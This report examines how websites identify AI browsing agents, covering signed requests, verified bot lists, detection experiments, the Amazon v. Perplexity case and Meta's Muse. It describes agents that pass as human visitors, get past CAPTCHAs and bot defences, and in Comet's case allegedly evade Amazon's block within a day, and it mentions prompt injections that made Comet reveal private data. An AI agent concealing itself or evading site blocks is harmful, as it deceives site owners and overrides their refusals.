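Around 12 October 2026, Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent Muse and one of its crawlers, without announcing it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, noticed the signatures in traffic. Segura saw only a relatively small number of signed requests and concluded that sites still need other methods of detection. DataDome sells such methods, but Google gives much the same advice to the sites its own bots visit.

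The IETF has moved more slowly than the companies. It approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025, and its *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* lists the end of April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the standard for final review. The group did not adopt the draft until 1 September. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change. The September version expires in March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

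### How a verified list works

With a verified list, each site doesn't have to investigate every domain that signs. The filtering company identifies the visitor, finds its entry in the list and applies the rule the site has chosen for that agent or its category. One such entry, Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, lists OpenAI as the operator and gives the address of the key directory.

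Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two requirements for verification. Bots must identify themselves honestly, by a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of IP addresses with a stable user agent string, or a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name registered for an IP address. A verified agent therefore need not sign its requests. Bots must also behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable request rate and not evading site owners' wishes. The robots.txt rule suits crawlers better than agents that act for a user, and would exclude Google-Agent if read literally.

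An operator applies through a form, declaring what the bot does, how it uses what it reads and who directs it. Cloudflare marks a bot as "direct" if only its operator can send requests with it, and as an "intermediary" if many users can. ChatGPT agent is an intermediary. Cloudflare warns that a site may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting everyone who uses the bot.

Until August 2026, Cloudflare's staff reviewed every application by hand. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* describes the automatic checks that replaced this process. Software looks for duplicates, checks that the user agent string doesn't overlap with another bot's, and tests whether the claimed proof of identity works. A bot that passes every check can enter the directory at once, and staff review the doubtful cases. The checks Laxman names mainly concern identity. A new bot has little conduct to examine, so the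 second requirement probably matters mostly later, when Cloudflare can remove a bot whose traffic doesn't match its declared purpose or whose operator leaves security flaws unpatched.

Cloudflare's current rules appear easier for small operators to meet than its old ones. A January 2025 copy of its *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that Cloudflare could find it in its sampled data. The July 2026 rules have no such minimum.

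By November 2026, Cloudflare's directory had more than 800 entries and received around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. These figures don't show how many AI agents have joined, because the directory also contains search crawlers, feed readers and services that check whether websites are working, and Cloudflare rejects some applications.

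Cloudflare used to let every bot on its verified list through automatically, but The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reports that a bot's category now determines its access. Cloudflare still recommends that most sites admit verified bots and agents. Many sites are likely to follow such advice, which gives the companies that keep these lists considerable power. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare intends to tighten entry to its list by requiring operators to show that they can hold their own users accountable.

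### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay

A shop may accept an agent's operator and still not know which customer the agent is buying for or how that customer will pay. In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare to address this. Rijo reports that they built Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth.

Visa's protocol also uses signed requests, but with different tags for browsing and paying, so a shop can tell which the agent is trying to do. The agent can add signed data about the shopper, which helps the shop match her to an existing customer account. It can also add signed payment details, such as an encrypted card credential. Visa approves the participating agents, so the shop relies on Visa's judgment of the operator as well as on the operator's control of a key.

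In the shoe errand, the shop or its filtering company would check the signature while the agent was still browsing, and let the agent past defences that might otherwise block it. At checkout, the shop could use the data about the shopper to find her account and delivery address, then pass the payment details to its payment processor. Web Bot Auth alone would support only the signature check.

There is little evidence that shoppers use these schemes. Akamai's *Bot Management for the Agentic Era* lists Visa's protocol among emerging standards. Rijo mentions one completed purchase, which Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank presented as the first card payment by an AI agent in the Netherlands. It shows that a bank, a card network and a shop can complete such a sale, but not how many merchants accept agents or how often people buy through them.

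## Studies of how many agents identify themselves and whether the rest can be recognised

Signing covers the agents of a few large companies. To study the wider market, some researchers have read developers' documentation to see whether agents identify themselves, and others have run agents on test websites to see whether a site can recognise them even when they don't.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

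Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They chose these from 95 candidates found with the help of language models. To qualify, an agent had to do most of a task without supervision, break a goal into steps, change things outside the chat window and cope with loosely worded instructions. It also needed some sign of public interest or commercial importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and people without programming skills had to be able to use it for general tasks. Twelve of the 30 were chat applications, 13 were platforms on which businesses automate office work, and five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen.

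Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, using only public material such as documentation, websites and demos. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved. Each of the seven took the same group of fields for every agent, so that one person judged each question throughout, and a colleague reviewed each entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four gave substantive comments.

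For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default for telling users or third parties that an AI was acting. The developers of seven agents published stable user agent strings and IP ranges, which a site could check. Six agents used Chrome-like user agent strings and residential or local addresses, which made their requests look like a person's. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. At least 16 of the 30 agents were in none of these last three groups.

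The figure of 21 is based on public documentation and does not measure how agents behave. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" in a field when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. An agent without documented disclosure may still introduce itself as an AI in every email it sends, and one with a documented policy may fail to follow it. Staufer and colleagues nevertheless summarise the result as most agents not disclosing their AI nature, and the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* repeats this. The data support only the claim that most agents have no documented disclosure. The difference between documentation and behaviour probably matters most for the business platforms, which generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and so may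 have no single default to document.

The six agents with Chrome-like strings were not necessarily disguised on purpose, because any agent that works inside the user's own browser has such a string. The intention is clearer for Browser Use, an agent with an open-source version, because its developer advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

### What has changed since the survey

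The AI Agent Index counted only one agent that signed its requests as of 31 December 2025, but Google and Meta have since begun to sign some of their agents' requests. According to Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026), Anthropic now publishes a user agent string and an IP list for Claude-Agent, which browses for users from Anthropic's servers. Some AI agents still have no recognisable string, according to the same list, which classes requests that Claude Code makes from users' own devices as unverified.

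The market has also shifted towards companies that sign their agents' requests. Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* reports October 2026 figures from HUMAN, which sells bot detection. Meta's Muse made 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN saw, and ChatGPT agent made 15.9%. The share from Comet, the Perplexity browser that Amazon sued over, had fallen from 41% in August to 3.6%. OpenAI had discontinued its Atlas browser, whose agent did not sign its requests.

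Coverage therefore looks much better when counted by requests instead of products, since a survey of products gives a niche tool the same weight as Muse. But HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises, which it does partly through signatures and user agent strings. Agents that pass as people are missing from the total, so these figures probably overstate the share of agent activity that comes from companies that sign.

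### Three experiments on recognising unlabelled agents

Staufer told the University of Cambridge that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a scraper. The Index did not test this, but three experiments in 2026 did. In each, researchers sent agents and people to websites they controlled and recorded the visits. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from known examples how to sort new ones. The experiments are Wang's FP-Agent, the study by Fayolle and colleagues, and one by Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*

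| | Wang | Kang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Atlas, Browser Use, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Skyvern | AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Skyvern | Browser Use, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, OpenClaw, Skyvern |
| Test sites | One site with flight booking, a shop and a forum | One site with seven pages of forms, buttons and pop-ups | Ten similar sites, nine of them with defences against bots |
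| Agent visits | 1,000 per agent | 30 per agent | 1,079 attempted in total |
| Human visits | 546 sessions by 56 students | 30 people | 40 visits by the researchers |
| Signals | Browser traits; typing, scrolling and mouse use | Timing of requests, connection settings, headers; typing, scrolling and mouse use | Network address, connection settings, browser traits |
| Result with all signals | F1 score of 1.00 | 100% accuracy | 99.3% accuracy |
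| Test on unseen agents | No | No | No |

The F1 score accounts for both missing members of a group and wrongly adding others to it. A score of 1 means no errors of either kind.

Behaviour on the page was the most useful signal for recognising agents in the two experiments that recorded it. Wang's classifier scored 0.999 using behaviour alone, but about 0.82 using browser traits alone, because several agents run in the same ordinary browser and share its traits. Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy using behaviour, compared with 77–86% using timing, connection settings or headers individually. Agents enter text and move around a page differently from people and from each other.

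Fayolle and colleagues excluded behavioural data so that a site could classify a visitor from a single visit. Network addresses and connection settings together gave 80.6% accuracy, which was enough to identify the cloud agents but not the local ones. Adding browser traits distinguished most of the local agents too. Stealth settings often made an agent more conspicuous, which suggests that products sold as "stealthy" aren't necessarily hard to recognise.

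Behavioural evidence takes time to collect. Wang's combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the F1 score passed 0.6 only after three requests. This may be quick enough for a shop, which can observe a visitor browsing before the checkout, but a news site will often have delivered the article by then.

### False alarms and unfamiliar agents

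A false alarm occurs when a detector mistakes a person for an agent. Wang's combined classifier raised none in testing, but the test set, a fifth of the data, included only about 109 human sessions. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarms in *n* independent human sessions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 109 sessions, that chance is still 5% when *f* is 2.7%, so a perfect score is compatible with wrongly flagging one human session in forty. For the 30 people in the study by Kang and colleagues, the corresponding rate is 9.5%. Fayolle and colleagues had only about eight human visits in each round of testing, too few to say much about false alarms.

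The human visitors were also unrepresentative. Wang's were all undergraduates at one university. People who dictate text or use screen readers may interact with a page quite differently, and these results don't show how a detector would classify them.

Participants in Kang and colleagues' study used the researchers' laptop, which kept the participants' addresses private. Some signals that appeared to identify "a human" may therefore have identified that laptop. When the researchers removed the signals most closely tied to a particular machine, connection settings became less useful for recognising people, but behaviour still separated every group perfectly. Fayolle and colleagues reduced this problem by running their local agents on the same two computers they used for the human visits.

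None of the experiments shows how well a detector works on an agent it was not trained on. Wang's classifier must assign every visitor to one of seven known agents or to the human group, so it cannot label a visitor as an unknown agent. Wang did test it on unfamiliar tasks, by training it on two of the three tasks and using the third for testing. The score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, because different tasks require different actions. With browser traits added, the score stayed between 0.93 and 0.97.

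New versions of a known agent could also be hard to recognise. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to get worse as agents change, but did not test it on later versions. Fayolle and colleagues noticed changes in several tools within four months.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that classifiers with only two categories, "human" and "bot", labelled 30–39% of AI agents as human, depending on the type of classifier. Adding a category for agents should help detect known products, but someone has to collect examples of each new one.

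The defences that sites already use did worse than the research classifiers. Wang turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception was Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it had identified itself. Wang did not test Cloudflare's paid products. In Fayolle and colleagues' study, Claude for Chrome and the open-source agent OpenClaw both got past every defence, including two kinds of CAPTCHA, with at least one of the models tested, though Claude for Chrome refused to solve one CAPTCHA on 20 occasions, citing its safety guidelines. All the agents left recognisable traces, but the defences did not reliably use them.

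### Tracing undeclared scrapers through chatbots

A site can also detect undeclared visitors later by tracing where its content turns up. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for the scrapers that supply chatbots with web pages, in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. A canary token is a unique detail planted in a text to trace where the text goes.

The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town, and the site filled them differently for each combination of user agent string and network. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, it had probably drawn on the second visitor's copy. A single match could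 be a coincidence, with a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000, so the researchers required at least two.

Eighteen chatbots gave usable answers. Six of them, including Grok and Kimi, repeated details that the sites had given only to visitors whose user agent strings named ordinary browsers, so a site that filters by those strings could not have picked them out. Ten chatbots returned details that the sites had given to search engine crawlers, which appeared genuine based on their networks. A publisher that blocks every crawler an AI company declares may therefore still have its content reach that company's chatbot through a search engine.

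Blocking bots did not stop most of the chatbots from returning content that scrapers had already collected. The researchers took half the sites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all bots on the others, but 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups.

These results concern scrapers that fetch pages, not agents that buy or post, and they don't establish who ran each scraper. A visitor that identified itself as a browser could belong to the chatbot's developer or to a company that sells the developer data. The method is useful for checking companies' public statements about their scrapers, but it would do little to help a shop recognise an agent making a purchase, because the agent may never repeat the shop's text where the shop can see it.

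### How many people a detector would wrongly flag

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when agents are rare. Packer (2026) reports in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, or about 1 in 300 once he excluded conventional bots.

Suppose a shop has 300,000 visitors a month, not counting conventional bots. At Packer's rate, 1,000 are agents and 299,000 are people. Suppose also that the shop's detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, a rate that the experiments above cannot rule out. It will flag 990 agents and 2,990 people, so about three-quarters of the visitors it flags will be human.

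In general, if *p* is the share of visitors who are agents, *d* is the share of agents the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the proportion of flagged visitors who are people is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

The table applies this formula to the same 300,000 visitors, with *d* fixed at 99%.

| Share of agents | False-alarm rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | People as a share of those flagged |
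|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 1% | 990 | 2,990 | 75% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.1% | 990 | 299 | 23% |
| 1 in 30 | 1% | 9,900 | 2,900 | 23% |
| 13 in 100 | 1% | 38,610 | 2,610 | 6% |

Experience with crawlers can mislead, as the last row shows, because crawlers are so common. Press Gazette's *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits* reports that AI bots, most of them crawlers, accounted for 13% of web sessions in one company's data in May 2026. At that share, few of the visitors a detector flags would be people. The same detector does far worse at finding agents that act for a user, because they are much rarer.

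Packer's estimate, like any detector's count, is subject to detection errors. If his service wrongly flagged 1 person in 300, it would report roughly this share of agents even if there were none. It may also miss agents that resemble people, which would make the true share higher. Packer sells detection, so he has no obvious interest in reporting a low number.

The share is rising. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded 12.5 million requests from browser-driving agents in August 2026 and 58.2 million in September. A larger share would make each flag more likely to be correct but would hardly reduce the number of people flagged, as the third row of the table shows.

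### Detection as an alternative to labels

The harm from false alarms depends on how the site treats flagged visitors. It can give them a CAPTCHA, which takes a person a few seconds, but some agents now pass these tests. Blocking flagged visitors is more effective against agents, but in the example above it would turn away 2,990 potential customers a month to stop 990 agents, some of which would have been buying something.

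Detection also provides less information than a label. The classifiers in these experiments recognise a product, such as Browser Use, but anyone can run Browser Use, so recognising it doesn't identify the person responsible for a fraudulent order. A signature at least identifies the operator's domain. Behavioural detection reduces privacy too, because a site must record how every visitor, human or agent, types and moves the mouse.

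The experiments also tested agents largely as their developers supply them. Wang found that these agents did not try to avoid detection by default, and expects the differences between agents and people to narrow. Kang and colleagues argue that imitating a person in every respect at once would take a lot of resources, but they did not test this. The high scores therefore apply mainly to operators who make little effort to hide. Many of these operators could sign their requests if they had a reason to.

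Detection can give operators a reason to identify their agents. The incentives that Chan and his co-authors proposed for identifiers work only if a site can recognise some unidentified agents, which even an unreliable detector can do. If unsigned agents often meet delays and puzzles while signed ones pass, an honest operator saves its customers trouble by signing. A person whom the detector wrongly flags can still get in by passing a test. Detection cannot replace labels, however, because an operator determined to stay hidden can still do so by spending money to keep up with each improvement in detection.

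## Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's unlabelled shopping agent

A site that cannot reliably detect unlabelled agents may go to court to stop them. Amazon did this in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity over a shopping agent that did not identify itself and kept using Amazon's site after Amazon asked Perplexity to stop.

### Amazon's demands

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of the dispute, taken from its complaint. In November 2024, a year before the lawsuit, Amazon objected to a feature through which Perplexity bought goods for its subscribers, using Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's shop until the two companies reached terms.

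In July 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional built-in agent called the Assistant. Amazon soon detected the Assistant shopping from customers' accounts. On 4 August, Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer that it required all AI agents to act transparently in its shop, and that Comet's agent was not allowed there at all. According to Amazon, he replied that Comet was not "agentic".

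Comet sent the same user agent string as Chrome, so Amazon could not pick out the agent by name. Amazon's engineers had to study network traffic and browser data for a fingerprint that distinguished the agent from ordinary customers. On 19 August, Amazon blocked the agent from customer accounts. The complaint alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the agent's string after Amazon had identified it.

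Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued four days later.

Amazon argues in its complaint that Comet broke with industry standards, because other browsers with agents use distinctive user-agent strings. Practice was more mixed, since the AI Agent Index found several agents with strings like Chrome's.

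### How Comet reaches a site

Comet's Assistant is a local agent, so if the woman who wants running shoes sends it to Amazon, her own browser requests each page. The Assistant sends screenshots of the pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as to open a particular product's page.

Perplexity's servers therefore receive the contents of Amazon's pages and determine what happens on them, but never contact Amazon. The appeals court considered EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) the clearest account of this. The digital rights group filed it with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

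The two companies largely agreed on how the system worked but disagreed about who was acting. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple being considered a visitor to the store. Amazon replied that Safari does not navigate a store on its own. It argued that the Assistant's actions are Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers direct it.

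### The injunction of March 2026

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and thereby obtained information, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. None of these elements requires an agent to carry a label, but the missing label mattered because it made it hard for Amazon to enforce its refusal of access.

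On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* quotes her finding of strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this reading, Comet needed Amazon's authorization even when a customer had given permission.

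The order required Perplexity to stop accessing the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Chesney, who had earlier indicated that the decision was close, suspended the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The appeals court then put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

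### Why the appeals court held that the user accesses Amazon

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested one in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to enter Amazon's computers.

The court rejected that analogy on 4 August and vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a protected computer. That word covers people and companies. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be "whoever" accesses Amazon. The court therefore had to ask whether Perplexity gained access by using it.

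The Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity receives screenshots from the user's browser and may send instructions back, but Smith held that these activities do not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers, which the user enters with the Assistant's help.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, though companies can sue under it. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress had intended this.

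Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA after it kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook, with its users' agreement, when Facebook had told it to stop. Smith pointed out that the *Power Ventures* court had assumed access without discussing it and concentrated on authorisation. Perplexity's preferred precedent did not fit well either, because it involved a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to users, and the Assistant appears to do more than that.

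The most contestable step is the inference that Perplexity never accessed Amazon because Perplexity's servers never contacted it. A hacker who takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to enter a bank's systems has surely accessed the bank, even though his own machine never contacted it. Comet's users, unlike the stranger, choose to run the software and set its task, but the comparison still suggests that control matters as well as the path of the traffic. Smith left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant enough to count as entering Amazon's servers.

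This reasoning did not depend on whether Comet identified itself. If the user is the one who accesses the shop, Perplexity does not, whether or not Comet is labelled. Concealment might have affected whether the access was authorised, but the court did not reach that question.

### What remained open, and the case since August

WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals ruling on how anti-hacking laws apply to agentic AI. Smith wrote that the ruling applied only to "access" under those laws and to the facts before the court. He did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law (the law of civil wrongs). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

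McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may not be "out of the woods just yet". Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds in comments on the article that courts may now examine exactly what an agent's provider does for its users, and that at some point not yet defined, the provider would become the one legally responsible. He recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but the company relayed their requests through its own IP addresses.

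On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked the court to dismiss it. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable.

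The court has since removed part of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). Amazon still has to prove those claims. The Ninth Circuit described a product in which only the browser on the user's machine communicates with Amazon, and its reasoning would not protect a version in which Perplexity's own servers did so.

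### Whether a user's agent has to identify itself

Amazon said in a public statement that companies whose software buys from other businesses should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compared these companies to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which do the same with airlines.

Perplexity replied that such an agent differs from a crawler or scraper because it belongs to the user. Its blog post, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, describes the agent as having "exactly the same permissions you have" and acting only at the user's request. The post likens Amazon's position to denying people the right to hire an assistant. By this argument, a customer who may buy shoes from her own account may also have software do the clicking,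 and the shop has no more right to be told about that software than about the browser features she uses.

A practical argument against labelling is that a distinctive user agent string would have let Amazon block the Assistant, as Smith notes. Amazon had told Perplexity even before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use its store, so it never offered access in return for a label. A truthful string would have ended customers' use of the Assistant on Amazon, whatever they wanted.

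The argument from permissions is persuasive about what an agent may do, but less so about whether the shop may know that it is dealing with one. A shopkeeper can ask a human assistant who she is and turn her away, even if she has her employer's permission to shop. Agents also pose risks that their users do not. Amazon's complaint cites security researchers who found that prompt injections could make Comet reveal private data. A shop that knows an agent is at work could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order. But the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of such risks weak. Only one of the examples from Amazon's expert involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

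Amazon's comparison with delivery apps is also imperfect, because a delivery app is a business that stands between the customer and the restaurant, whereas Comet works inside the customer's own account. Amazon's stronger argument is that Perplexity, unlike an ordinary browser maker, helps decide which buttons to press. That is a reason to disclose that an agent is acting, but it does not establish that a shop may refuse every agent its customers choose. Amazon's statement treats disclosing an agent and accepting a shop's refusal as a single obligation.

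### What each company stood to gain

Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to NDTV Profit, and an agent that goes straight to a product is of little use to advertisers. Perplexity's lawyers wrote that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" in a filing quoted in Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon denied that missed advertising was its concern and said its reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery.

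The denial is hard to accept in full because Amazon's own complaint lists advertising among the harms. Advertisers pay for ads shown to people, so Amazon has to filter out views by agents before it bills advertisers. Labels would make this filtering much easier, which gives Amazon a reason to want them even on agents it is happy to allow.

Amazon also competes with Perplexity. Its Buy For Me tool lets people shop across brands inside Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon's chief executive told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to makers of other agents and expected to work with them over time. Amazon therefore has an interest in choosing which agents enter its store and on what terms, which it can do only if it can keep the others out.

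Perplexity would rather not negotiate those terms. Educated Guesswork points out that a browser agent uses the same links and forms as a person, so it can work on a site whose owner has made no arrangements for it and does not want it there. Access to the largest shops without a contract is very valuable to a company selling such a browser. In its appeal, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), Perplexity argued that the injunction would let platforms use criminal laws to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install.

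### What the ruling changes for labelling

The March injunction made it legally risky to run an unlabelled agent on a site that had refused it. The August ruling removes much of that risk under the anti-hacking laws, at least in the Ninth Circuit and for agents built like Comet. Operators that were considering a label only because they feared such a lawsuit now have less reason to add one.

The benefit goes mainly to local agents. The operator of a cloud agent cannot rely on the fact that helped Perplexity most, because its own servers contact the shop. *Power Ventures* also remains a precedent against companies that keep accessing a site after its owner tells them to stop. A cloud operator that signs its requests may therefore face more legal risk than one whose local agent passes for a customer's browser, although the difference comes from where the software runs, not from the signature.

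Sites can still require labelling in their contracts, as Amazon has done in its Conditions of Use. Those terms bind customers most clearly, and few shops will want to sue their customers for using a browser. Closing an account or showing a warning is more realistic, and in September Amazon began showing warnings to people who sent Meta's agent, Muse, to its shop. Goldman warns that if many sites set such terms, people could incur serious legal liability by failing to check whether each site permits their software.

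The ruling does not require Amazon to admit Comet, and Amazon can still try to block it by technical means. But Amazon says its first block took significant work by numerous engineers and lasted a day at most. Smaller shops could not easily repeat that effort for every new version of every agent. The Ninth Circuit also did not decide whether an operator may lawfully evade such a block.

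## Meta's Muse and the Personal Agent Protocol

On 8 September 2026, five weeks after the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that browses, fills in forms, books appointments and buys things for its users. In an engineering post published at the launch, Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity". Search Engine Journal points out that the phrase comes from a passage on data policy, which tells users that what they do with Muse can affect the ads they see. The phrase also fairly describes what a site receives, because Muse drives an up-to-date Chromium browser and the site records what looks like an ordinary visit by a customer.

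Muse had passed 5 million downloads by the end of September, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, had blocked it by then.

### Amazon's block

Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon shop from Muse, and Meta declined. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Amazon began blocking the agent on the night of 20 September. People who sent Muse to the shop got a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, which they had accepted as customers.

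Amazon gave three reasons for the block: Meta had never told it that Muse would visit, Muse "doesn't identify itself when it browses", and Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had described the storage on launch day. The credentials stay in a virtual machine (a computer that exists as software on a larger one) set aside for each user. The model handles only stand-ins, which a separate program swaps for the real credentials as a request leaves the machine. Two days after the block, Search Engine Journal found no independent check of this design and no evidence from Amazon that it was unsafe.

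Amazon wants agents to do more than identify themselves. Its terms prohibit the use of "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). It also wants agents to act transparently and coordinate with the businesses they visit. After the Muse block, its spokeswoman again pointed to delivery apps, for which she called an opt-in requirement standard practice. Under such a rule, an agent cannot use a shop until the shop agrees. Amazon does not apply this rule to Buy for Me, its own agent for buying from other brands, which identifies itself but includes brands unless they opt out.

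Amazon could not use robots.txt to ask Muse to keep out, because Meta's documentation lists five crawlers but gives no user agent string for Muse. On 22 September, Amazon's file asked 99 named agents, including three of Meta's five crawlers, to keep out of the entire site.

Amazon could nevertheless tell Muse from its human customers, but it has not explained how, so other shops cannot copy its method. Muse runs on servers, so Amazon may have identified it by its network addresses, or by how it moves around a page, which was the best signal in the experiments on test sites. Addresses are not reliable, because personal agents can browse from residential ones, according to Profound (2026), a marketing company that sells a tool for detecting such agents.

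Another difference from Perplexity's Comet is that Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud, according to Meta (2026), so its requests to a shop don't come from the customer's own machine. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a company might control an agent enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself, and Muse is a much better test of that than Comet was. Meta could reply that each user has her own virtual machine and shares it with the agent, which would make her the visitor. Amazon avoided the issue by relying on its contract with the shopper. Meta is not a party to that contract, so the shopper gets the warning.

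### JPMorgan Chase and the other banks

On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". He named Muse and Instinct, a text-message concierge. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* quotes him as fearing "rogue agents", possibly thousands of them. A spokeswoman confirmed that the bank does not let third parties obtain customers' credentials and log in for them. Agents can still read some data, such as balances, through a connector like Plaid, but they cannot send money or pay bills. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that the bank has set no date for changing this.

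Other financial companies took positions within days. The chief executive of Charles Schwab said that his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents, including Muse, to move clients' money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. That figure covers only the attempts Schwab recognised, so it would exclude any agent that passed for the client.

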